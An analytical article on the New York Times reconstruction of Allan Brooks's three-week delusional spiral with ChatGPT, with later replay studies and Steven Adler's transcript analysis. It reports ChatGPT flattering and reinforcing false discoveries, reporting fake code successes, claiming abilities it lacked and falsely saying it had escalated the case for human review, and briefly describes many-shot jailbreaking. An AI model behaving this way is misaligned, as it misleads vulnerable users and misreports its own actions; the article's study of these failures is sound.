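# The New York Times reconstruction of Allan Brooks's delusional conversation with ChatGPT (August 2025)

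## The conversation of May 2025 and how the Times's experts read it

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter from Cobourg, Ontario, spent three weeks in conversation with OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. He came to believe, falsely, that they had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting banks and governments and power a levitation machine. After he stopped believing this, he wrote about it on Reddit, and two New York Times reporters, Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman, asked him for his chat history. The Times published their reconstruction on 8 August 2025. The case is an unusually well-recorded delusional spiral, meaning a long conversation in which user and chatbot build up a false belief together, each turn confirming the last. The press often calls such cases "AI psychosis", but the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*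 points out that this is not a clinical diagnosis.

Brooks gave the Times the full export of his ChatGPT account, more than 3,000 pages with about 90,000 words from him and over a million from ChatGPT. Nobody at the paper claims to have read all of it. According to a note at the end of the syndicated text, DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, the reporters worked from the part that begins on 6 May. They read hundreds of pages, used AI systems to query excerpts by theme and summarize the logs by day, and wrote code to check statistics about the conversation. They sent selected parts to outside experts, whose readings therefore rest largely on the reporters' selection. The Times also discloses that it is suing OpenAI over the use of its copyrighted work.

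Two later accounts add dates and wording. Brooks has sued OpenAI, and his lawyers reproduce several of ChatGPT's replies, with time stamps, in Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025). The complaint is one side's case, but the quoted messages are useful. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), a profile of Brooks in the magazine Toronto Life, gives dates for most of the events.

### Sycophancy and the update of April 2025

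Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and praise the user more than the facts support. It comes at least partly from training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether users like the response. People tend to like hearing that they are brilliant, so a model trained this way becomes more likely to tell them so unless another signal counteracts it.

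Just before Brooks's conversation, OpenAI had released an extremely sycophantic version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update, which finished rolling out on 25 April, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal, among other changes. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Users complained, and on 28 April the company began to withdraw the update. It announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that people were back on "an earlier version with more balanced behavior".

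Brooks asked his first question about pi eight days after OpenAI began withdrawing the April update. If the rollback was complete, as OpenAI said on 2 May, the flattery he met came from the version OpenAI considered balanced, not from the update. Milton and the complaint both place the update in the run-up to the conversation.

### From pi to "Chronoarithmics"

Brooks, a divorced father of three, had already used ChatGPT for a couple of years. He had asked it for recipes, for advice during his divorce, and once whether shepherd's pie would kill his dog. He told the Times that it had always seemed to be right and that his trust in it grew.

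On Tuesday 6 May, Brooks's eight-year-old son had him watch a sing-song video for memorising 300 digits of pi. Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms, and it gave the textbook answer, the distance around a circle divided by the distance across it. The conversation moved on to number theory and physics. Brooks said the usual mathematical methods seemed to him like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful".

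Helen Toner, who reviewed the transcript for the Times, puts the turning point here. She describes the replies as "pretty straightforward and accurate" up to this point and flattering after it. Toner is a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and she sat on OpenAI's board until she and others tried to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. She is therefore not neutral about the company, but the change she describes is easy to see in the quoted messages. By Milton's count, ChatGPT told Brooks that he had "pierced the veil" only 36 messages after the first question about pi.

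Around midnight, Brooks asked whether he sounded crazy or delusional. ChatGPT answered that he was "not even remotely crazy". When he objected that he had never finished high school, it gave examples of people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci.

Toner explains this kind of answer by calling chatbots "improv machines". A language model predicts the next word from patterns in its training text and from the conversation so far (its context), so it tends to build on what has already been said, much as an improvising actor builds on a scene. By midnight the scene was about a gifted outsider on the edge of a breakthrough, and advice to get some sleep and talk to a friend would not have fit. Toner adds that the tendency to stay in character can override the safety behaviour that companies train in, and that this becomes more likely as the conversation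 gets longer.

The word counts fit Toner's account rather well. ChatGPT wrote about eleven words for every one of Brooks's, so most of the text it was continuing was its own. Praise it wrote on the first evening became part of the text on which it based its next reply. Toner's account is still an interpretation made by reading the transcript afterwards. It explains why reassurance was the likely continuation, but doesn't show how a different model, or the same one with a shorter history, would have answered.

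Over the next two days, Brooks and ChatGPT developed a theory that numbers "emerge" over time and take on new properties rather than staying fixed. ChatGPT named it "Chronoarithmics", with variants, and suggested trying it on the knapsack problem, a puzzle about which items to pack for the greatest value under a weight limit. It talked Brooks through setting up an online workspace to run programs in Python, a programming language he could not read. By the evening of 8 May, it was telling him that he had something worth patenting.

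Brooks sent his friends screenshots from the start, and they did not dissuade him. Louis, his best friend of 20 years, replied that he might be onto something, and later told the Times that he had been a little jealous. The friends gave Brooks a kind of outside opinion, but they were judging the same confident prose he was and, as far as anyone reports, knew no more mathematics than he did.

Brooks also reached the limits of the free service. ChatGPT wrote that an upgrade would let them work "almost like lab partners", according to the Tech Justice Law Project, and he paid for a subscription. Five days into the conversation, he named the chatbot Lawrence, after a running joke among his friends that he would one day get rich and hire a British butler.

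### Whether cross-chat memory made it worse

Toner also suggested that cross-chat memory, a ChatGPT feature that brings information from past conversations into new ones, could keep the scene going when a user starts a new chat. A new chat should normally break the scene because the model has only the new question to work from, but she said that with this feature a fresh chat is "actually not fresh".

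In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, the programmer Willison (2025) drew on another researcher's investigation to describe how the memory feature seemed to work. ChatGPT keeps a running summary of the user's earlier conversations and inserts it into the context of each new chat. When Willison asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume, the result included a sign for Half Moon Bay, the town he lives in, which he had mentioned in other chats. If the same thing happened in Brooks's account, a new chat would have started with some summary of Chronoarithmics in its context.

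Did he have the feature, though? The Times says that OpenAI released it in February. The dated updates on OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) don't bear that out:

| Date | What became available |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | A first test of memory, for a small portion of free and Plus users |
| September 2024 | "Saved memories" for free accounts: notes that the user can view and delete |
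| 10 April 2025 | Memory drawing on all past chats, for the paid Plus and Pro plans |
| 3 June 2025 | A lightweight version of the same for free accounts |

The Times may have taken its month from the February 2024 test. TechRadar's *OpenAI just upgraded memory for ChatGPT* (2025) adds that the April release went to Pro subscribers first, with Plus to follow, and does not list Canada among the excluded countries.

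Brooks started on a free account and, according to Milton, upgraded on 8 May. His lawyers say he bought Plus. Milton says he bought Pro, but the $20 a month that the Times reports is the price of Plus. So on 6 May, when the flattery began and ChatGPT first reassured him about his sanity, it had at most saved notes to draw on besides the conversation itself. The conversation's text was enough context for either reply. From 8 May he probably had the fuller memory, which was on by default, but the Times does not report his settings.

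That means Toner's suggestion may still hold for the later weeks, but it can't explain how the conversation began. The direct evidence for it is also thin. The Times reports that delusional chats were reported more often around the time the memory feature arrived, but free users didn't get the feature until June, so the timing matches less closely than it first appears. OpenAI wrote on 2 May that it had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

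### Broken codes, security agencies and a force-field vest

Brooks's requests for proof led the conversation to encryption. Lawrence ran what it called simulations and said that one of them had broken the industry-standard encryption that protects payments and private messages.

The Times asked Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician whom many regard as the finest of his generation, whether the ideas had any merit. Tao said a new way of thinking could in principle solve such puzzles, but neither the formulas nor the programs persuaded him. The formulas mixed the technical meanings of terms with looser, everyday ones, which he called a red flag for a mathematician. ChatGPT had first written real programs, but when those made little progress, it reported success anyway. Tao said that a language model asked for code to verify something will often take the path of least resistance and "cheat like crazy."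 At one point ChatGPT also claimed it could work on the problem while Brooks slept, which it could not do.

Just before three in the morning on 13 May, Brooks asked whether Lawrence was stuck in a role-playing loop that existed only inside their conversation. Lawrence replied, in a message the Tech Justice Law Project reproduces in full, that it was not role-playing and he was not hallucinating. It told him that he had cracked 1024-bit keys, and that nobody inside a story would be debugging syntax. That last argument is bad, but one can see why it worked on Brooks, who really had spent nights fixing errors in code. Fixing them gets a program to run, but a program can run without breaking any cipher, and he had no way to tell whether his did. Tao thought the look of the replies made matters worse, since long, polished answers in numbered lists seem rigorous whatever they contain. Small print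 under every conversation did warn that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

Brooks believed that broken codes would put the world in danger, and on 15 May he began sending warnings drafted by Lawrence to the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and others. In one of them he claimed to have breached the new "post-quantum" algorithms, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers. He called the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and insisted that the person who answered write down his message. On Lawrence's advice he added "independent security researcher" to his LinkedIn profile. The one person who replied, a mathematician at a US federal agency, asked for proof.

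Lawrence attributed the silence to the seriousness of the findings. On 17 May it told Brooks that at least one national security agency was now probably watching him in real time. He texted Louis to forget everything and tell no one. According to Milton, Brooks began checking through the curtains before going out and looking for unfamiliar faces when he dropped his son at school.

While Brooks waited for the agencies to call back, Lawrence proposed talking to animals through "sound resonance", a levitation machine, and a vest with a bullet-stopping force field. Brooks priced the vest at $400. Lawrence also gave him Amazon links for laboratory equipment and wrote business plans that included jobs for his friends. On 18 May he asked if it had become self-aware. It said it had not in the human sense, then said that with him it was the closest to sentience it had ever been.

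Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford who has studied how chatbots respond to people in mental-health crises, was struck by how urgently ChatGPT told Brooks that there was a threat and that he must act now. Moore speculated that the model may have picked up the narrative arcs of thrillers and science fiction from its training text, or that the cliffhangers may come from OpenAI optimising ChatGPT to hold users' attention, which the company denies. It's impossible to tell from a transcript which is right, because the replies would read the same either way. The first explanation fits Toner's account, since someone who continues a story about broken codes and unanswered warnings will eventually bring in surveillance.

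### Fifty reality checks, and the end of the story

The Times says that Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times and that it reassured him every time, but does not explain what it counted as a reality check. His lawyers give the same figure. So do Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues in a write-up of chatbot-related cases, but they rely on press reports, so their figure is not an independent count. Jutla and colleagues also quote one of his questions: "You're not just hyping me up, right".

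All fifty reassurances came from the same system, which composed each answer from a history that already contained the earlier ones, so they were weaker evidence than they presumably felt to Brooks. Milton reports that Brooks once wrote that he had lost his mind and needed human help, and that Lawrence answered with compliments. When his older brother told him to snap out of it, Brooks passed this on to Lawrence too. In its reply of 19 May, Lawrence sorted the brother's worry under headings, argued that Brooks was not having delusions of grandeur, and offered to help him write a simpler version for his brother.

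Brooks did try another chatbot. Around the middle of the month, Google's Gemini, which he had through work, told him that he would be a modern Einstein if the theory held up. Gemini's praise was conditional, but Lawrence agreed with it wholeheartedly. Brooks asked Lawrence if it realised what a hype man it had become, and its joking plea of guilty comforted him for a moment. Milton is the source for this first attempt, as the Times mentions only the second. Between the two attempts, there was a last adventure involving a supposed alien message decoded from radio signals. Brooks also emailed dozens of researchers, and when even the junior ones ignored him, he began to think that the silence meant something else.

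On 24 May Brooks asked Gemini again, this time as a neutral hypothetical. It put the chances of such a discovery being real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". The Times attributes Gemini's better judgement to its receiving the whole story in an opening message. Lawrence defended the work. Brooks passed each chatbot's replies to the other for half an hour, until Lawrence conceded that it had reinforced a narrative that only felt airtight.

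ChatGPT's confession listed what Brooks had been through, including the skipped meals and the calls to security agencies, but this shows only that those details were in the model's input. In the complaint, Brooks's lawyers take the list as a sign that "the product and OpenAI were aware" of his state. By that evening Brooks was writing as someone who felt betrayed, and remorse was the fitting continuation, as praise had been on 6 May. Some of the contrite messages were also false, including the claim to have reported the conversation to OpenAI. According to the Times, ChatGPT recognised his distress and suggested professional help only after the illusion had broken, when Brooks wrote that his mental health was "2000x worse".

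### Was it a manic episode?

Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist who runs the Lab for Mental Health Innovation at Stanford, read hundreds of pages of the chat for the Times. She thought Brooks appeared to show "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features", pointing to his long hours without enough food or sleep and his grandiose belief that his inventions would change the world. She also considered his cannabis use significant because cannabis can cause psychosis. In her view, the chatbot quickly turned a small problem into a serious one.

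Part of her case is the time Brooks spent in the conversation, which the Times puts at 300 hours over 21 days, or a little over 14 hours a day. The Times doesn't explain how it arrived at the total, and its note on method mentions only code to "validate statistics". Any such figure depends on how long a pause between messages still counts as conversation. From 6 May to the confession on 24 May is 19 days, which would make it nearly 16 hours a day for a man who kept his job throughout. Milton and the complaint both put it at more than ten hours a day. Rough arithmetic also suggests a lower total. Reading a million words at 250 a minute takes about 67 hours, and typing 90,000 at 30 a minute takes another 50. The remaining 180 hours or so would have to be thinking, running code, rereading, or time with the chat merely open. The published evidence doesn't establish 14 hours a day of continuous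 conversation, though that doesn't make the pattern healthy. He was demonstrably up at three in the morning, and he told ChatGPT that he was obsessed from waking until he fell asleep.

Brooks rejects the point about cannabis, saying that he had smoked for decades without psychological trouble. This is a weaker reply to Vasan than to a general claim about the drug, because the Times reports that he was smoking more than usual as the stress grew. He worried that he had an undiagnosed illness, and in July he began seeing a therapist, who reassured him that he was not mentally ill. The therapist told the Times that he did not think Brooks was psychotic or clinically delusional.

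Part of the disagreement may be over which symptoms "psychotic" requires. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin told Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that the cases his team analysed showed clear signs of delusional beliefs, but none of the hallucinations or disordered thought that would suggest a more chronic disorder such as schizophrenia. Brooks, as the Times describes him, seems to fit much the same pattern. Timing probably explains more of the disagreement. Vasan read what Brooks wrote in May, at the height of his belief, while Brooks's therapist first met him in July, some weeks after he had given it up, and a manic episode can pass in that time. Neither the Times nor Milton mentions a clinician who examined Brooks while he held the belief.

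## Would other chatbots have done the same? The Times's test and later studies

Most reported delusional spirals involve ChatGPT, but that may only be because so many people use it. When the Times published the story, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and its competitors had tens of millions, according to the syndicated text at DT Next. The reporters gave parts of Brooks's conversation to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to see how they would have responded to him.

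They did this through each company's application programming interface (API), which lets software developers supply a conversation history and request the model's next message. The reporters supplied excerpts of the real dialogue, each with fewer than 20 messages and ending with one from Brooks, and Claude or Gemini replied in ChatGPT's place. Both answered much as ChatGPT had, regardless of where in the conversation they started.

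In one example from the Times, Brooks had written that he never doubted the chatbot, was obsessed with the conversation, and hadn't eaten that day. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. The advice to eat was good, but a worried friend would have connected the missed meals with the obsession, as Vasan did when she listed possible signs of mania. The three replies treated the hunger as a practical matter and didn't question his belief in the breakthroughs. If anything, they made it more convincing by combining praise with concern for his health.

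### Why Gemini gave two different answers

Gemini had rejected the same story when Brooks described it in a new conversation on 24 May. In the test, Gemini was continuing a conversation in which several replies had already accepted the story, and the Times attributes the different answers to this.

This fits Toner's improv account. The natural reply to a stranger's claim to have broken modern encryption is an assessment, but after several confident replies about the breakthrough, it is another confident reply. The model also can't tell that a different company's product wrote the earlier replies, because an API presents a supplied history in exactly the same form as the model's own replies, as Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) point out in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*. They compare the effect to many-shot jailbreaking, where an attacker fills the context with examples of forbidden behaviour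 and the model becomes more likely to reproduce it as the number of examples grows. Brooks wasn't attacking anything, but a page of Lawrence's replies could affect a model in a similar way.

The fresh start probably doesn't explain everything, though. Gemini was also new to the conversation in mid-May, when it gave Brooks conditional praise, and by 24 May he was asking a more neutral question. The Times doesn't say which version of Gemini he used at work, so the reporters may have tested a different one. It also doesn't report putting the same question to the same model with and without the conversation history, which would isolate the effect of the history.

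### What a single reply can show

The excerpts already contained ChatGPT's flattery, so the test measured whether Claude and Gemini would stop encouraging a delusion that was under way, not whether they would have started one. On 6 May Brooks had only made a remark about four dimensions and had no theory yet. If a model had answered that remark soberly, the conversation might never have reached Chronoarithmics.

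Each model also wrote just one reply per excerpt. A chatbot that goes along with Brooks once may still object three messages later, and he gave ChatGPT more than fifty chances to object. The short excerpts could have affected the results in either direction. The full history ran to more than 5,000 exchanges, so Claude and Gemini were shown much less flattery than ChatGPT had in its history, but also fewer of the warning signs.

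The note on method doesn't give the number of excerpts or how many times the reporters ran each one, and a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The Times doesn't print the replies or explain how it judged them to be similar.

### What Anthropic and Google replied

Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, told the Times that in long conversations chatbots can have trouble recognising that they have wandered into absurd territory and correcting course. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain this result very well, because Claude had received fewer than 20 messages. She said Anthropic was working to make Claude treat users' theories critically and express concern at mood shifts or grandiose thoughts. The Times reported that the company had introduced "a new system" for this, but did not name it.

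The "system" Askell described was probably a change to Claude's system prompt, the instructions that Anthropic places at the start of every conversation in its app. Anthropic's *System Prompts* includes one for Claude Opus 4 from the summer of 2025, which tells the model to evaluate theories critically "rather than automatically agreeing or praising them". Claude should also voice concern openly if a user shows signs of mania or psychosis, and watch for a growing detachment from reality even when the conversation begins harmlessly. These instructions match nearly every point of Askell's description, although neither the Times nor Anthropic's page makes the connection. By April 2026 Anthropic also had a "long conversation reminder", which it adds to a user's message to keep Claude to its instructions. The reminder sounds more like a "system", but it matches less of what she described.

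According to the same page, these prompt updates don't apply to the API, which the reporters used instead of the Claude app. If the identification is right, they tested Claude without the safeguard that Anthropic was describing to them. Someone using the app that August might have got a more sceptical answer.

Google's spokesperson pointed to a warning on a corporate page that chatbots sometimes "prioritize generating text that sounds plausible over ensuring accuracy". This fairly describes factual errors, but it has little to do with a chatbot congratulating a man who says he is obsessed and has stopped eating.

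### Nineteen users' logs, and a larger version of the test

Jared Moore, who had read Brooks's transcript for the Times, later studied similar conversations. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, 391,562 messages in all. Many of the participants came from a support group, and Moore and colleagues thank Brooks for helping to find them. They used a language model to label the messages with 28 codes for what users or chatbots did.

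The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. Nine of the 19 logs involved novel pseudoscientific theories, and in two the user felt they needed to tell authorities such as security agencies or the media. So what happened to Brooks was not unusual among people who reported harm. The labels are rough, however. The labelling model's agreement with the human majority, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.566 overall and only 0.08 on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities. That code would cover Lawrence's claim to work through the night.

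The study supports the Times's account of a spiral but does not show whether other companies' chatbots are just as prone to one. GPT-4o accounted for 81.0% of the chats and GPT-5 for another 11.8%, but these shares may again only reflect ChatGPT's popularity.

The logs made it possible to run a test very similar to the Times's on a much larger scale. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 stretches of up to 20 messages from 18 users' conversations and had models from several companies reply to each user message. Another model judged the replies. As in the Times's test, the conversation before each message always came from the original transcript, so no model had to continue from its own answer. The table gives the rate of delusional content, which includes endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient and claiming abilities the chatbot lacks.

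| Model | Rate of delusional content in Moore and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Original replies (mostly GPT-4o) | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, non-reasoning | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |

This supports the Times's result for Gemini. The two models most closely related to the one the reporters tested went along with delusions in more than half of cases, more often than GPT-4o did on the same histories. It is much weaker evidence about Claude Opus 4, because the study's comparison included only later Claude models. The larger Claude models did not always do better, since expressions of attachment and similar relationship behaviour rose from 13.6% in the small Haiku 4.5 to 27.0% in the large Opus 4.7.

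The GPT-4o row shows that a single reply can mislead. Given the same histories again, GPT-4o produced delusional content far less often than the original chatbots had, although it had written most of the original replies. Part of the gap arises because the researchers chose stretches in which the chatbot had behaved badly, and a second try will usually look better than the worst moments of the first. The original conversations may also have involved system prompts or memory that the replay lacked. Either way, a model that goes along with a delusion half the time can look completely compliant or quite sensible on one try. Running GPT-4o again would have given the Times a useful baseline, but its note mentions no such run.

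When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time. That rate rose to 41.1% when the researchers put 350 earlier messages before the excerpts. A test with fewer than 20 messages may therefore understate the problem.

These percentages also depend on the model used as the judge. GPT-5.1 did the judging here, but the paper reports the same accuracy and agreement with human raters as the earlier study of the logs, which used a Gemini model for the labelling. Those figures therefore don't establish how well GPT-5.1 agrees with people. Moore and colleagues also warn that replies a model didn't write may lead it to behave in ways it never would in a conversation of its own. The same caveat applies to the reporters' test.

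### A longer history and newer models

Nicholls and colleagues, psychologists and computer scientists at the City University of New York and King's College London, also gave models a conversation history they had not written, but a much longer one. In September 2025 a researcher held a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 Instant while playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn user who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be developing consciousness, and Lee thought he could edit reality. The team then gave five models sixteen test prompts with no history, with the first 50 turns, and with the full conversation. Human raters scored the replies for risk and safety.

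GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did badly and tended to get worse as the history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant did well, and the longer history led them to intervene more firmly. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* quotes answers to Lee's request for help with a letter to his family. Gemini warned that the family would try to "fix" him. GPT-5.2 refused to present the simulation as literal truth and drafted a different letter that included the line "I'm not okay trying to carry this by myself anymore." In another exchange, Claude urged Lee to step away from the mirror and call someone.

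The Times's result applied to two models from mid-2025 and didn't hold for every later chatbot. Claude Opus 4 went along with Brooks after fewer than 20 messages, but about six months after its release Anthropic had a model that resisted Lee after 116 turns. Gemini 3 Pro, however, still went along, even though it was newer than the Gemini the Times tested.

The study also bears on Toner's view that a conversation becomes more likely to go wrong as it gets longer. *The Psychogenic Machine (2025)*, which had induced such behaviour in scripted scenarios of 12 steps, predicted that longer and more realistic conversations would be more harmful still. That seems true of GPT-4o, but not of the two safer models in this experiment. Perhaps a model that can recognise delusions does so more easily when the history is full of obvious ones. Delusions in real logs may be less obvious, and in the replay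 test GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, produced more delusional content when the histories were longer. The two results are not strictly comparable because the models and conversations were different.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises the design for covering only five models, using a loosely controlled script that adapted to the chatbot's replies, and leaving out delusions about the AI itself. The last criticism is hard to reconcile with Anima. A bigger concern is that all the results come from one invented conversation about a simulated universe. Lee showed signs of illness from the start, whereas Brooks began with a child's video about pi.

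### Conversations that start from nothing

None of these replays shows how a model behaves when it writes its own side from the beginning. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues tested this in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a Princeton-led audit published in April 2026, but only for OpenAI's models. They tried 14 opening messages on GPT-4o and GPT-5, both through the API and in the ordinary ChatGPT window, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who could follow the chatbot into delusion but was not supposed to lead it there. In the ChatGPT window, research assistants copied the messages back and forth by hand. Two research assistants graded every reply, rating the strength of each instance of a behaviour from 1 to 3. The scores below are averages per turn.

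| Average score per turn in Kirgis and colleagues | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Delusion reinforcement | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Pushback | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |

GPT-4o reinforced delusions heavily even when it had written every earlier reply in the conversation itself, which supports the view that it could have produced Brooks's transcript without existing flattery to build on. GPT-5 reinforced delusions much less, though it still rarely pushed back. The audit classed only one opening message as intellectual exploration, a question about the brain's magnetic fields, and in that conversation GPT-5 behaved much more like GPT-4o. One prompt is very little evidence, but intellectual exploration is the audit category closest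 to Brooks's idle question about pi.

The comparison of the API and ChatGPT makes the Times's result harder to interpret. GPT-4o did worse through the API than in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 did slightly better, so there is no simple way to correct the results of an API test. GPT-4o's replies in ChatGPT were less delusional than its API replies at first, but there was little difference after turn 15, a point Brooks had well passed by the first evening.

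The audit is small, and its graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 between their scores for individual behaviours. Its simulated users had no memory of earlier chats, because the researchers used ChatGPT's temporary mode. There is no equivalent audit of Claude or Gemini, so the results can't show whether either of them would have started Brooks's spiral.

Even repeating the Times's test might not settle the matter, because a model can change while its name stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues compared their GPT-5 results from the API in early October 2025 with mid-August results from an earlier benchmark, Spiral-Bench, which used the same endpoint (the address developers use to reach a particular model). Negative behaviours outweighed positive ones by about ten to one in August, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed.

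## Steven Adler's analysis of the full transcript, October 2025

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, asked what OpenAI could have noticed about Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT and how the company treated him afterwards.

Adler spent nearly four years at OpenAI. According to *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, from The Cognitive Revolution, he worked on product safety, including the release of GPT-4, and on tests for dangerous capabilities. He left in late 2024 and warned publicly in January that AI companies were racing ahead without adequate safety measures. After reading the Times story, he contacted Brooks, who gave him the full transcript. On 2 October 2025 he published *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* in his newsletter, Clear-Eyed AI. The blog entry *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025) reprints a long extract.

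Adler is a critic of OpenAI, his former employer, but he also knows how its systems work. He says he "sifted through" more than a million words, though he may not have read every one. He could search the full transcript, whereas the Times's experts saw selected parts.

### The reports ChatGPT never filed

After the story collapsed, Brooks wanted OpenAI to fix ChatGPT for other users. He wrote that someone needed to report this to the company immediately, and ChatGPT answered that it was going to "escalate this conversation internally right now." Brooks no longer trusted its claims, so he asked for proof. ChatGPT said that phrases such as "report yourself" and "I'm in distress" automatically set off a critical moderation flag, and claimed to have set one off manually as well. When he asked for the status of the report a few hours later, ChatGPT said that the session had produced several critical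 flags and was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident."

OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no means of sending a conversation to a human reviewer. ChatGPT's claim about automatic flags may have been right, since OpenAI may well have had software that reacted to certain phrases. But Landymore notes in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that ChatGPT can't see whether such a flag has gone up, so it was making the claim up even if it happened to be right.

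Adler asked OpenAI because the messages had made him doubt what he knew. He told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*, that ChatGPT was so adamant he wondered if it had gained the ability since he worked there. His doubt was reasonable, because companies keep adding tools to their chatbots. Users can't easily check a chatbot's description of its own tools, and Brooks had even less information than Adler.

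Toner's improv account also applies to these messages. When a customer demands that someone report a serious fault, the natural continuation is a helpdesk reply with an escalation, a severity level and a case status.

ChatGPT's false claim to have reported the conversation is dangerous because a user who believes it has no reason to make a real report. Adler mentions another distressed user, who believed ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives and died in a confrontation with police in April 2025. Brooks was suspicious enough to write to OpenAI himself.

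### What OpenAI's support team answered

Brooks told the support team that he wanted to "formally report a deeply troubling experience." He described how ChatGPT had put the fate of the world in his hands, encouraged him to build a tractor beam and an energy shield, and urged him to contact the National Security Agency. He offered the full transcripts and wrote that the experience had severely affected him psychologically. He feared that others might be harmed before they could get away.

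According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025), Brooks received several automated messages before he got a reply addressed to him personally. That reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and adjust its stored memories.

Brooks asked whether the team had even read his email. He wrote that he was reporting psychological harm, not asking about personality settings, and asked OpenAI to escalate his report immediately to the legal team or to Trust & Safety, the staff who deal with dangerous uses of a product. OpenAI sent another stock message, this one about hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods fluently. It encouraged him to approach ChatGPT critically and to give a thumbs-down to any individual response that was incorrect or otherwise problematic, although his complaint was about three weeks of responses.

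The Times also reports a message from a support agent, who wrote that Brooks's case went beyond the usual errors and showed "a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement in our systems." According to DT Next, this message seemed to come from a person, after formulaic replies that seemed to come from an AI system.

The two accounts are consistent if the stock replies in Adler's post are the ones the Times calls formulaic and the admission came afterwards. In that case, Nolan's summary that the support teams failed to grasp how serious the situation was fits the earlier replies but is too sweeping for the last one. The admission is still weaker than it sounds, because the quoted words don't identify which safeguard failed, and neither account mentions anyone at OpenAI examining the transcript before the agent wrote them.

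This is the most solid of Adler's criticisms because it doesn't depend on any statistics. Brooks told OpenAI plainly what had happened and offered the evidence. But he did so only after he had stopped believing in the discovery, so better support could not have shortened his three-week delusion. It could have helped him afterwards and prompted OpenAI to look for other users in the same position.

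### The classifiers OpenAI already had

Adler also argues that OpenAI could have noticed the problem without waiting for Brooks to write in. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study of emotional uses of ChatGPT. They also released the study's classifiers, which automatically label whether a message shows a given behaviour. OpenAI created the public code repository, *Classifiers for "Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being in ChatGPT"* (2025), on 17 March, seven weeks before Brooks asked about pi.

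Each classifier gives a language model a piece of conversation, with the last message marked, and a question about that message, such as whether the assistant used a pet name. The model outputs yes, no or unsure. The earlier messages are included only as context.

The first set has 25 classifiers. Five check a whole conversation for a broad theme: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem or dependence. The other twenty check for narrower signs, twelve in the user's messages, six in the chatbot's, and two in an exchange between them. To save computation, the software runs a narrow classifier only when a related broad one is positive.

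Phang and colleagues built these tools to study emotional attachment, not delusion. They give pet names, mirroring and personal questions as examples of what to look for in the chatbot's messages. The labels Adler used may come from a second, larger set that Phang's team also released but did not use for most of its analysis.

They validated each classifier on "a small set of internal conversation examples" and expected some mistakes. They presented the results as descriptive statistics about patterns of use, not as precise readings of individual conversations. The labels had some outside support because they correlated with survey answers from around 400 users. For instance, people who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers for affection and support-seeking more often. This supports the affection labels but is little evidence of whether a classifier can recognise a false scientific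 breakthrough.

Adler ran some of the classifiers on a sample of 200 messages from Brooks's conversation. Zeff reports that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages in the sample showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness.

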